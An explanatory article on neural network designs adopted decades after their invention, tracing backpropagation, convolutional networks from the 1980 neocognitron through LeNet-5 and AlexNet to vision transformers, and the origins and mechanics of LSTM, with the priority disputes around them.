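# Neural network architectures revived decades after their invention

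## What counts as a revival, and why an idea can wait

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such networks recognise faces, transcribe speech, and translate and write text. A network's performance depends partly on its architecture, the fixed plan of which operations it performs and how they connect. Many architectures in use today are old. The convolutional network, which came to dominate image recognition in the 2010s, dates from around 1980. Long short-term memory (LSTM), which was used for much of the world's machine translation around 2017, dates from the 1990s. Parts of current language models go back to papers from 1991 and to control engineering from about 1960. A revival is the wide adoption of a design years or decades after someone first described it.

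### Weights, training and backpropagation

The simplest neural network is older than the computer. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2022) points out that the method of least squares, which Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805, is mathematically identical to a small linear network. Such a network multiplies each input by a number, called a weight, and adds up the products. The weights are set to make the squared errors on known examples as small as possible. A modern network stacks layers of units that each compute a weighted sum like this one and pass it through a nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). Without that function, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear formula.

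Training means finding good weights. A toy network with one input, one middle unit and one output can illustrate the process, with the nonlinear function left out to keep the arithmetic short. If the input is 1, the first weight is 2 and the second is 3, the output is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 1. The gradient gives the rate at which the error rises as each weight grows. Here the error rises at a rate of 2 per unit of output (twice the miss of 1), and the output rises by 3 per unit of the first weight and by 2 per unit of the second. Multiplying these rates gives a gradient of 6 for the first weight and 4 for the second. Gradient descent then moves each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 1.94 and 2.96, the output becomes 5.74, and the squared error falls from 1 to about 0.55. Training a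 real network repeats this over many examples and, in the largest models, for billions of weights.

In a deep network, computing every such product from scratch would repeat most of the work. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and moves backward one layer at a time, reusing the rates it has just computed, so one sweep gives the gradient for all the weights. Schmidhuber stresses that this procedure is distinct from the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz published in 1676. Backpropagation is the efficient way, among many inefficient ones, to apply the chain rule to a large network. By Schmidhuber's account, the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa was the first to publish the method, in 1970.

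### Convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks

A convolutional network slides small filters over its input. A filter might have nine weights in a three-by-three square, and the network records how strongly each patch of an image matches it. Because the network uses the same nine weights on every patch, it needs far fewer weights than one that connects every unit to every pixel, and it can recognize a pattern anywhere in the image after learning it in one corner. Further layers shrink the resulting maps and apply new filters to them, so later layers respond to larger and more complex shapes. Filters can also slide along a sequence such as a sound recording, but a short filter covers only a short stretch of time, so connecting distant moments takes many layers.

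A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a summary of the past, called its state. In the simplest version, the new state is a function of the old state and the current input, hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ), where W and U are weights that stay the same at every step. The state has a fixed size regardless of the sequence's length, so a text twice as long takes twice as much computation to process. When the network is trained, backpropagation treats a thousand steps as a thousand layers, and the gradient tends to shrink before it reaches the early ones.

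The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, has no state that it updates from step to step. For each position in the sequence, it calculates a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. Attention compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values. When the model processes a pronoun late in a paragraph, it can thus draw directly on a name near the beginning. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence's length, from about a million for a thousand positions to a hundred million for ten thousand.

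These families differ in how much of their work can run at the same time, which turned out to matter a great deal. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units originally meant for drawing images, is fast only when it has thousands of independent calculations to do at once. Convolution supplies them because no patch of the image has to wait for another, and attention supplies them too. A recurrent network of the kind above must compute its states in order, since state 500 depends on state 499, which depends on state 498. The GPU can process many separate sequences side by side, but each still takes its full number of steps. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024), a survey of recurrent models, lists parallel training among the main reasons why transformers overtook the alternatives. Transformers have this advantage during training, when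 the whole text is available in advance. When writing new text, a transformer must finish one word before it starts the next, and a recurrent network is more efficient because its state has a fixed size.

### Four dates for one design

Measuring how long a design waited requires choosing a start date and an end date from at least four candidates: when someone first describes the design, when someone first gets it to work, when it first clearly beats rival designs on a task people were also trying to solve with them, and when most practitioners adopt it.

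LSTM, a recurrent network designed to keep its gradient from vanishing over long sequences, shows how much the length of a wait depends on the dates chosen. Schmidhuber, who invented it with Sepp Hochreiter, traces its basic principles to Hochreiter's diploma thesis of June 1991. A technical report followed in 1995 and the main peer-reviewed article in 1997. Schmidhuber's group had its first success with speech in 2004 and won three handwriting contests in 2009. Google began using LSTM for speech recognition on Android phones in 2015. The wait was 24 years from the thesis to the phones, 12 from the article to the contests, and only five from the speech result to the contests, so a writer can exaggerate how long the field overlooked an idea by choosing the earliest hint and the latest deployment.

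The most useful measure for comparing designs is the time from a design's first description to its first clear win over the leading alternatives on a contested task. Contest results show when a design won and which designs it beat, whereas adoption is gradual and depends on budgets and habits as well as merit. For LSTM, the delay was 12 years, or 14 counting from the technical report.

### When two designs are "the same idea"

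To say that an idea was delayed also assumes that the old design and the successful one are the same, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on every date.

The best-known claims of early priority come from Schmidhuber. *Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2019) collects the ideas that his group in Munich published in 1990 and 1991, when, he writes, few people were interested. The newest version, *Munich 1991* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2026), traces the present AI boom to that group. Schmidhuber acknowledges that featuring his own team's work so prominently implies a conflict of interest, but considers it his duty to write the history anyway. Anyone can check the dates of his reports and theses, but the links he draws from them to later systems need closer scrutiny.

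One such link concerns ResNet, the Microsoft image network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2015. Schmidhuber describes it as a version of his team's Highway Network with the gates (learned multipliers that control how much information passes) always open. The Highway Network was about seven months older, but he also traces the underlying principle to Hochreiter's thesis, and by that count ResNet's idea had waited 24 years.

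The transformer is a harder case. Schmidhuber holds that his March 1991 report on "fast weights" described a close relative of it, with a simpler form of attention and without one normalising step. In *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter post about the 2026 essay, akmaier accepts that the core calculation is formally the same and cites a 2021 proof that Schmidhuber co-authored. The post then lists what the 2017 paper combined: a scaled form of attention, several attention operations side by side, information about position, normalisation, a training recipe, and matrix shapes that suit the hardware. The idea waited 26 years if we take it to be the shared calculation, but hardly at all if we take it to be the combination.

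Yann LeCun, who did much to develop convolutional networks and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected this way of giving credit as "flag-planting" in a 2022 interview, ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*. He said that writing an idea down is easy and a long way from getting it to work on a toy problem, then on a real one, then explaining in theory why it works, and then deploying it. These stages roughly match the four dates above. Schmidhuber replied that he had never claimed all the credit for whoever comes first, and that the inventor should get credit for inventing and the popularizer for popularizing. The two agree on that principle more than their tone suggests, but they disagree strongly about particular cases. Schmidhuber holds that generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, are an instance of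 a method he published in 1990. LeCun says this turned out not to be true, and Schmidhuber answers that LeCun gives no reasons.

LeCun has also made the point as a joke, in a post reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX*. He says that he wrote down f(x) = 0 in high school, that every algorithm is a special case of it, and that he therefore invented everything. The joke does not refute any of Schmidhuber's claims, several of which rest on specific equations, but it does show that calling a system a "special case of" an older scheme proves little unless the older scheme is narrow. A stricter test is whether a competent reader of the old paper, with modern hardware and data, could have built the later system without inventing anything further.

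Backpropagation has also been through a dispute of this kind, which ended more peacefully. When Schmidhuber attacked a prize citation for crediting Geoffrey Hinton with the method, Hinton agreed that he had not invented it, as Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports. David Rumelhart, Hinton's co-author on the famous 1986 paper, had found it independently, long after people in other fields had. Hinton claimed only to have clearly demonstrated that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, and said that this made it popular. Gary Marcus's *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* relays another history of the method, from the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg, which includes Paul Werbos in 1974 and David Parker in 1982. So many rediscoveries make it harder to say that the idea simply waited to be revived. Hinton says that he and his colleagues did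 not know the history when they first published, so the earlier publications had not helped them.

LeCun's own record can be challenged in the same way. In *the false glorification of yann lecun*, Marcus argues that LeCun did not invent convolutional networks and was not the first to train them by backpropagation.

### Four reasons for a delay

A good design may wait because it needs more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model) than anyone can afford, or more training data than anyone has collected. It may also lack a component that the later, successful version adds. Or nothing may be missing, and researchers neglect the design because they have not read the paper, do not believe it, or are busy with something else.

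Each reason for the delay predicts something different. If compute was the obstacle, the old design should win with little change once machines are fast enough, and it should lose a fair test limited to the compute available earlier. If data was the obstacle, the design should start winning after a larger dataset becomes available. If a component was missing, removing it from the revived design should remove the advantage. Neglect is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that the design could have won years earlier with the compute, data and components available then.

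The timing of a revival doesn't by itself show why the idea had to wait. Schmidhuber estimates that compute has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941, which makes it 10,000 times cheaper after 20 years and a million times cheaper after 30. Every design revived after decades therefore returned to far better machines, whatever had delayed it. Cheaper compute also helps rival designs, so it explains a revival only if the old design gains more from it than its rivals do.

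An idea can also wait for several reasons at once, as the later history of backpropagation shows. Before 2010, by Schmidhuber's account, many researchers thought that a network with many layers had to be trained on unlabelled data before backpropagation would work. In 2010 his colleague Dan Ciresan used plain backpropagation, by then 40 years old, to train deep networks on GPUs and set a record on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The wait for fast hardware was clearly part of the delay. But others had already run shallow networks on GPUs in 2004, and the belief that plain backpropagation could not train deep ones gave people little reason to try. Because GPUs improved between 2004 and 2010, the historical evidence can't settle how much of that six-year gap was due to hardware and how much to the belief.

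If good designs lay unused for decades, others may lie unused now, in old journals or in recent papers that nobody has tested at scale. This makes the common argument that competition has already found the good ones look weaker, but how much weaker depends on why the designs went unused. We learn a good deal about how well researchers search from a design that would have won ten years earlier had anyone run the experiment, but little from one that needed a million times more compute than its inventors had. The known cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the old designs that came back, and nobody keeps a list of those that researchers tried again and dropped.

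## Convolutional networks, from 1980 to the breakthrough of 2012

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, published the first convolutional network in 1980 and called it the neocognitron. He based its design on the work of the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found two kinds of cell in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells respond to an edge of a certain orientation at one spot, and complex cells respond to such an edge anywhere within a small region. Fukushima alternated two corresponding kinds of layer. Units in the first kind compared small patches of the image with a pattern, using the same weights at every position. A unit in the second kind became active if any of a group of neighbouring units in the layer before it was active. With a few such pairs of layers, the network could recognise handwritten digits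 that were slightly off centre or misshapen.

The neocognitron had the design of a modern convolutional network, except for how it found its weights. It learned without labels. The unit that responded most strongly to a pattern strengthened its connections to that pattern, and the other units in its group copied the result. The early layers therefore settled on features that were common in the images, whether or not those features helped to tell a 3 from an 8. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) credits the neocognitron with the alternating layers, and notes that no procedure such as backpropagation was available at the time to train all the layers towards a common goal.

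Backpropagation already existed, but researchers on neural networks had not picked it up. Linnainmaa had published it ten years earlier, and the same 1998 paper notes that control theorists had described the basic idea in the early 1960s. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, a lecture to chip designers, LeCun (2019) adds that slow multiplication was another reason. Until the 1980s, he says, network models used units whose output was either on or off, because a machine can then form the weighted sums by addition alone. Such a unit has no useful gradient, since a slight change in a weight nearly always leaves the output unchanged. Backpropagation needs units with graded outputs, which LeCun estimates became practical only when workstations approached a million multiplications and additions per second.

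This explanation doesn't fit Fukushima's neocognitron well, because its units already had graded outputs. It lacked a training method that had been published in other fields, so the first nine years of the delay seem to have come from a missing component and, in part, from neglect.

### Weight sharing and the network of 1989

LeCun joined AT&T's Bell Laboratories in late 1988 and combined convolutional networks with backpropagation there. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained a network on 7,291 digits from envelopes that had passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office and tested it on 2,007 others. They scaled each digit to 16 × 16 greyscale pixels and gave the network ten outputs, one for each numeral.

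The first hidden layer has 768 units in 12 groups of 64, which the team called feature maps. If every unit took input from all 256 pixels, the layer would have 256 × 768 = 196,608 weights, or 27 for each training digit. A network with so many weights can nearly memorize its training examples and then fail on new ones. The team connected each unit only to a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, which reduced the count to 25 × 768 = 19,200. They then made all 64 units in a feature map use the same 25 weights, each on its own patch. This weight sharing reduced the count to 12 × 25 = 300. These counts exclude the biases, the constants that units add to their sums.

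Sharing reduces the number of weights to learn in this layer to 300, but the computer still carries out 19,200 multiplications there for every image. The training procedure also barely changes. Backpropagation computes a gradient for each connection as if its weight were independent, and the program then adds up the gradients of all connections that share a weight.

With its later layers and the biases, the whole network had 64,660 connections and 9,760 adjustable parameters. After three days of training on a Sun workstation, it misread 102 of the test digits, or 5.0%. The team also trained an ordinary network with one fully connected hidden layer of 40 units, which misread 8.1%. The ordinary network had about as many parameters (10,690), so the convolutional network's advantage came from how its designers had arranged them. The convolutional network had six times as many connections and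 needed about six times as much calculation per image, so even in 1989 the design's strength was using extra computation to improve accuracy without extra data.

Alexander Waibel's speech network of the same period shared its weights along the time axis, which is one reason LeCun's claim to the first convolutional network is debatable. Both projects were clearly close to the limit of what their machines could do. Waibel's training run took 18 days on a small supercomputer, and he suggested building large networks out of smaller ones, each trained separately. LeCun's group replied that its runs took only three days, so it didn't need to do this.

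### Karpathy's reconstruction

In the March 2022 blog post *Deep Neural Nets*, Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, tried to find out how much better the 1989 network could have been if its designers had known what later researchers learned. He rebuilt the network in modern software, trained it, and then improved it one step at a time while leaving its size almost unchanged.

His laptop finished the original training schedule in about 90 seconds, some 3,000 times faster than the Sun workstation. The rebuilt network made 82 errors on 2,007 test digits. He first changed the outputs, which the 1989 team had trained towards the values −1 and +1 by squared error, and treated them as competing probabilities. This removed every error on the training digits but did not reduce errors on the test digits, a sign that the network was now memorising. He next switched to AdamW, a form of gradient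 descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and pulls the weights slightly towards zero. He then shifted the training images by up to one pixel at random, so that the network was rarely trained on the same image twice. Finally, he added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training (here a quarter of the inputs to the largest layer), and replaced the old S-shaped unit function with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero.

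| Version | Test errors out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| Original network, 1989 (on the original digits) | 102 |
| Reconstruction | 82 |
| + outputs as competing probabilities | 87 |
| + AdamW | 72 |
| + random shifts of one pixel | 43 |
| + dropout and ReLU | 32 |
| Reconstruction with seven times more data and no modern methods | 54 |
| Modern methods and seven times more data | 24 |

The modern methods together removed about 60% of the errors. Training on 50,000 digits instead of 7,291, without the modern methods, removed about a third. The modern methods need 80 passes through the training digits instead of 23, and Karpathy estimates that they would have lengthened the 1989 training run from three days to almost 12.

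These figures call for considerable caution. The original digits appear to have been lost, so he took the same number from MNIST, a later and larger collection, and shrank them to 16 × 16 pixels. These digits are probably easier, since his plain reconstruction made 20 fewer errors than the original even though he had to guess how the first hidden layer was connected to the second and used a simpler training algorithm. The 1989 paper also attributes most of the network's mistakes to digits that had been badly separated from overlapping handwriting, and no training method can restore a missing stroke. The same changes might well have helped less on the original digits. Small differences in the table mean little, because with so few errors, chance could account for the gap between 32 and 24. He also judged every change on the same test digits, which tends to make the final version look better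 than it is.

Even if it is discounted somewhat, the result helps explain the delay. A 12-day run was feasible in 1989, since Waibel had already done one that took 18 days. The hardware could therefore have trained a better network, but the team lacked a handful of techniques, some of them very simple. People discover such techniques by experiment, and experiments were slow. Twenty of the kind that Karpathy could run in an afternoon would have kept the Sun workstation busy for two to eight months. Scarce compute held back the design directly, by limiting its size, and indirectly, by slowing the search for the missing techniques.

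He soon ran out of improvements that needed little extra computing power. Several famous later inventions, including residual connections, matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer.

### LeNet-5 and the bank cheques

The Bell Labs group got its bigger computers during the 1990s and enlarged the network accordingly. LeNet-5, which LeCun and colleagues presented in 1998, takes images of 32 × 32 pixels and has seven layers with about 60,000 adjustable parameters, six times as many as the 1989 network. The first layer applies six filters of 5 × 5 pixels. The second averages the resulting maps over blocks of 2 × 2, because the exact position of a feature matters little once the network has detected it. The third applies 16 new filters to combinations of these maps. This pattern continues, with more maps and lower resolution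 at each stage.

The group also assembled MNIST for this work. Its 60,000 training digits were written by Census Bureau employees and by high-school students, whose handwriting was much messier. LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of the test digits, and 0.8% after the team added 540,000 artificially distorted copies to the training set. Random distortion, which produced one of the main gains in Karpathy's reconstruction, was thus known by 1998. Training took two to three days on one processor of a Silicon Graphics server, about as long as the smaller network had taken nine years earlier.

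Researchers evidently chose the size of their networks by what a machine could train in a few days. "Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" (1998) says that in 1989 a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have required several weeks of training and more data than existed, so nobody even considered one. Between 1989 and 1998, the people who understood the design best were free to enlarge it, wanted to, and did so as fast as machines and datasets allowed.

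NCR, a maker of banking equipment, also built LeNet-5 into a commercial system for reading the amounts on cheques. Banks considered such a system worth buying if it could read half of all cheques with less than 1% error and pass the rest to clerks. NCR's system was one of the first to do this on a realistic mixture of business and personal cheques. It read several million cheques a day according to the abstract of the 1998 paper, but millions a month according to the introduction. LeCun later estimated that by the late 1990s his team's system read between 10% and 20% of all cheques in the United States.

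### The years of the support vector machine

By then most researchers in machine learning had turned to other methods. The most popular was the support vector machine (SVM), which came from the same laboratory. Two of its inventors, Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, worked with LeCun, Jackel and colleagues on *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a comparison of methods for reading digits. An SVM separates two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. To obtain curved boundaries, it acts as if the description of every image also included the products of its pixel values. It never computes these products, because comparing the new image with selected training images, called support vectors, gives the same answer. Finding the best boundary is a standard quadratic optimisation problem with a single best solution, whereas the result of training a neural network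 depends on the initial weights and many design choices.

In the comparison on MNIST that LeCun and colleagues published in 1998, a regular SVM misread 1.4% of the digits and the latest variant 0.8%, the same as LeNet-5. A regular SVM needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to read one digit, roughly 35 times as many as LeNet-5, and the more accurate variants needed even more. A slimmed-down version needed no more than twice as many as LeNet-5 and misread 1.1%. LeCun and colleagues were most impressed that the SVM had no built-in knowledge of images. It would have scored just as well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, which would have ruined a convolutional network's accuracy.

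A researcher in 1998 could make a decent case for the SVM from these numbers. It matched a network that specialists had refined for a decade, it needed no special design, and on a dataset of a few thousand examples the computation it required hardly mattered. The case against it was the 1998 paper's prediction that the networks' advantage would become "more striking as training databases continue to increase in size". The prediction turned out to be right, but most problems other than handwriting and speech had no large labelled database on which to test it.

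LeCun gives four reasons for the loss of interest: slow computers, the small number of tasks for which collecting many labelled examples was worth the money, the work of writing software to train networks, and the unwillingness of companies to release such software. Typical workstations ran about ten million operations per second, so training even a simple convolutional network could take weeks. His group had its own program from 1987, but it became open source only in 2002, when few people were interested. Researchers elsewhere who wanted to check the Bell Labs results first had to write a simulator. The argument that available tools influence what people research later became known as the hardware lottery.

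Special chips did not help. Bell Labs built a chip called ANNA that ran a convolutional network about 500 times faster than the best workstations of the day. It came close to commercial use, but the engineers ended up running the network as software on ordinary signal processors, and within two years general reconfigurable chips had caught up with ANNA.

In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, LeCun recalls a "black period" in which people ignored or even mocked neural networks, and he stopped working on them himself from 1996 to 2002. He is not a neutral witness, but some evidence from the middle of the winter supports him. In 2003, Patrice Simard and two colleagues at Microsoft trained a convolutional network that misread only 0.4% of the MNIST digits, against 0.56% for the best SVM. The lead was small, many regarded the task as solved, and the result changed few minds.

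The evidence suggests that a lack of data held convolutional networks back the most in these years, followed closely by a lack of computing power. Neglect made things worse because fewer people looked for the missing components and nobody was in a hurry to collect the large datasets on which the networks would have done well.

### Graphics processors

In 2006, Kumar Chellapilla and two colleagues at Microsoft, including Simard, published the first convolutional network trained on a GPU. They rearranged the convolutions into large matrix multiplications, which the GPU ran about three to four times faster than a plain implementation on an ordinary processor. The speedup was useful, but waiting a couple of years for better processors would have brought as much, and GPUs were still awkward to program for anything other than graphics.

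Four years later the gain was larger. Dan Cireşan, at the Swiss institute IDSIA, set his MNIST record in 2010 with a plain fully connected network rather than a convolutional one. It had many layers and millions of weights, and it misclassified 0.35% of the digits. The best plain networks in the 1998 comparison had misclassified 2.45% of the same test images, even with distorted copies in the training set. The GPU does not account for all of this improvement, because Simard's group had already brought a shallow plain network down to 0.7% in 2003 with more lifelike distortions. The rest came mostly from a much larger network and an enormous number of distorted images, both of which required the GPU's speed.

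In 2011 Cireşan's group moved convolutional networks to the GPU and entered them in a contest for recognising German traffic signs. A committee of their networks misread 0.54% of the signs, while human volunteers averaged 1.16%. The best rival program, a convolutional network from LeCun's laboratory at New York University, misread 1.69%, and the best entry of a different kind, which used decision trees, misread 3.86%. This was arguably the first clear win for convolutional networks, 31 years after the neocognitron and 22 years after the first version trained with backpropagation. One could argue for an earlier date based on their use in reading cheques, where their advantage was more in cost than in accuracy.

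LeCun writes that computer vision specialists largely ignored the record results convolutional networks achieved in this period in pedestrian detection and in labelling the parts of a scene. The years from about 2009 to 2012 are the part of this history best described as neglect, because the hardware was on sale in shops and the results had been published.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

Computer vision specialists paid attention to convolutional networks once the networks won a contest in their field. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues, then at Princeton, had published ImageNet in 2009, a collection of millions of photographs that they had sorted into thousands of categories with the help of paid workers on the internet. From 2010 an annual contest used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.3 million training images. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and its "top-5 error" was the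 share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The winning program's error was about 28% in 2010 and about 26% in 2011. Both winners used hand-designed features, followed by a trained classifier such as an SVM.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet competition with the network now called AlexNet. Its best version, which also used additional ImageNet photographs, had an error of 15.3%. Without those photographs the team reached 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. LeCun, who rounds the drop to "from 25% to 16%", says that the result shocked computer vision researchers and that almost everyone in the field was using convolutional networks within two years. He partly credits the team's decision to release its code, which contained all the small tricks the result depended on.

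AlexNet has five convolutional and three fully connected layers, arranged much like those of LeNet-5 in the 1998 paper. It has about 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5, and training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs. Krizhevsky was not the first to run convolutional networks on GPUs, as LeCun points out, but his program could handle much larger and deeper networks than earlier programs could. The new parts were dropout, which reduced overfitting, and the ReLU.

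ImageNet was probably the last missing requirement. The photographic datasets commonly used before it had only thousands or tens of thousands of images, and a network of AlexNet's size would have memorised them. Sufficiently fast GPUs appeared at about the same time as ImageNet, and dropout only in 2012, so the winning combination existed for perhaps a few months before somebody used it. A plainer network without dropout could probably have won the first contest in 2010, given a good GPU program, though this is uncertain. Either way, competing researchers overlooked the design for about two years once they had the means to make it win on photographs, much less than the 32 years between the neocognitron and AlexNet.

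### The forty years of the ReLU

One component of AlexNet, the rectified linear unit, was older than the neocognitron. Fukushima had used it in 1969 in an earlier model of vision, but it became standard only after 2010. It required no new hardware, and a computer can check whether a number is negative faster than it can evaluate an S-shaped curve. At first sight, this seems the clearest case of neglect in this history, because the improvement had been in print for 40 years.

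The ReLU's advantage over S-shaped functions grows with the depth of the network. At every layer, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the slope of the unit's function. The sigmoid, the classic S-shaped function, has a slope of at most 1/4. After three layers, these factors alone leave at most 1/64 of the gradient, which suitable weights and step sizes can make up for. After 12 layers, they leave at most about one part in 17 million. The scaled hyperbolic tangent that LeCun's networks used is steeper in the middle but just as flat at both ends, so its gradient also fades when many units receive large sums. The ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 for every positive sum, however large. But it also has a corner at zero and a slope of zero for all negative sums, which made some researchers doubt that a network could learn with it.

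The benefit should therefore be small in a shallow network and grow with depth, and the experiments are consistent with this. When Karpathy put ReLUs into the 1989 network and changed nothing else, he saw no substantial gain. The AlexNet paper reported that a four-layer convolutional network reached a given training error six times faster with ReLUs than with hyperbolic tangents. LeCun credits ReLUs and dropout with making it possible to train networks of a dozen layers by backpropagation alone.

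One experiment measures final accuracy and the other measures speed of training, and Karpathy's is a single test on a tiny network. Still, they suggest that neglecting the ReLU did little harm for most of the 40 years. In 1989 nobody could train a network large enough for the ReLU to matter much. A researcher who had read Fukushima's paper and tried the function would probably have seen no difference and gone back to the usual one. The neglect did more harm in the 2000s, when deep networks seemed untrainable by backpropagation alone and changing one line of the program would have removed part of the difficulty. Because the lack of the ReLU mattered only at large scale, a search confined to small experiments could easily have tested and rejected it.

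### Convolution against attention

Convolutional networks dominated image recognition for most of a decade. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google challenged their lead with the vision transformer. It cuts an image into patches of, typically, 16 × 16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and applies attention to these as a language model does to words. Its attention layers do not favour neighbouring patches, so the network must learn from examples what is built into a convolutional network. When the Google team trained it on the 1.3 million images of the ImageNet contest, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, but it scored higher than they did when trained on 300 million images.

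The result resembles the 1998 contest between the SVM and the convolutional network, but with the roles changed. At that time, the SVM made no assumption about the layout of an image, and the convolutional network was expected to gain more from additional data. The effect also appears at a very small scale. Karpathy shrank a vision transformer until it roughly matched the 1989 network in parameters and computation, trained it on the same few thousand digits, and could not get it to recognize them as well.

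It is less clear whether the transformer's lead on large datasets comes from attention itself. In 2022, researchers at Meta and Berkeley modernised a convolutional network with larger filters and the training recipes used for transformers. The result, ConvNeXt, matched the vision transformers of its time. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images. The networks matched vision transformers trained with a comparable amount of compute. These results suggest that much of the transformer's apparent advantage came from newer training methods and more compute.

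The field has nevertheless mostly moved to transformers, which in 2025 and 2026 are the usual choice for large general-purpose image models, at least where developers disclose the design. One practical reason is that a system that handles both text and images can use the same kind of layer for both. Convolutional networks remain common in cameras, phones and factory equipment, where memory is limited and training sets are small. Meta's DINOv3, a family of image models from August 2025, includes both types. Its largest member is a vision transformer with seven billion parameters, which Meta used to train smaller models for devices with less computing power. Several of these smaller models are ConvNeXt convolutional networks.

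## LSTM, from the 1991 diagnosis to its dominance in the 2010s

The fading gradient that held back deep image networks does even more harm in recurrent ones, where every step counts as a layer in training. Speech recognisers usually cut a second of sound into 100 steps, so a recurrent network that processes one short sentence is hundreds of layers deep. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student of Schmidhuber's in Munich, explained in his 1991 diploma thesis, written in German, why such networks fail to learn. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published a similar analysis in English in 1994, and later papers usually credit both.

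### Why the gradient vanishes

The simplest case is a recurrent network with a single unit, whose state is hₜ = tanh(w hₜ₋₁ + u xₜ), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. If the old state changes slightly, the new state changes by dₜ times as much, where dₜ is the weight w multiplied by the slope of the hyperbolic tangent at that point. A change in the initial state passes through every later step, so its effect 100 steps later is a product of 100 such factors:

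∂h₁₀₀/∂h₀ = d₁ × d₂ × … × d₁₀₀

The gradient for the earliest inputs contains nearly all of this product. If every factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003 and the network learns almost nothing from those inputs. If every factor is 1.1, it is nearly 14,000 and the gradient explodes. With many units, the weight w becomes a matrix. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for the gradient to vanish: the matrix's largest singular value (the most it can stretch any list of numbers) is below 1/γ, where γ is the steepest slope of the unit's function. That threshold is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and 4 for the sigmoid.

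A programmer can control an exploding gradient by scaling it down whenever it exceeds a set size. In *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) point out that vanishing is harder to deal with because the gradient as a whole does not become small. Recent inputs still contribute at full strength and mask the contribution of early ones. The error keeps falling as the network learns short-range patterns, even though it learns nothing about long-range ones.

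Bengio and his colleagues also proved that if a recurrent network stores a bit of information in a stable state, to which it returns after a small disturbance, its gradient must vanish. This result made the problem look inescapable. The gradient vanishes because it measures the later effect of a disturbance, and a disturbance from which the network recovers has no later effect.

### A memory that changes by addition

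Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, gave the network memory cells whose new content is the old content plus a new term, cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜzₜ. A change in the old content carries over in full, so the factor for each step is exactly 1, and the product over a thousand steps is also 1. They called this path the constant error carousel and reported that LSTM could connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

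The version in common use has one more gate. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out its formulas, which look like this without some optional connections from the cells to the gates:

| Part | Formula | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | zₜ = tanh(W₁xₜ + R₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁) | new content, between −1 and 1 |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + R₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂) | how much of the candidate to store |
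| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W₃xₜ + R₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃) | how much of the old content to keep |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W₄xₜ + R₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄) | how much of the content to pass on |
| Cell | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ | the long-term memory |
| Output | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | what the rest of the network receives |

The W and R terms are weight matrices, and the b terms are biases. The sigmoid, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item.

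Suppose a network reads computer code and one of its cells records whether a bracket is open. At the opening bracket, the candidate and the input gate are both close to 1, and the cell's content rises to about 1. For the next 50 characters the input gate stays near 0 and the forget gate near 1, so the content hardly changes. The output gate opens wherever a closing bracket could come next. When the bracket closes, the forget gate drops to nearly 0 and clears the cell. The gates have their own weights, and they learn this behaviour as backpropagation trains those weights along with the rest of the network.

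On the direct path from one cell content to the next, fₜ replaces the plain network's factor dₜ, and it includes neither a weight matrix nor the slope of a squashing function. The gradient can still vanish or explode along the other paths, which lead through the output hₜ₋₁ into the gates. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber left these paths out of the gradient calculation during training. Alex Graves and Schmidhuber restored them in 2005, which made the gradient exact and let programmers check their code against a numerical estimate.

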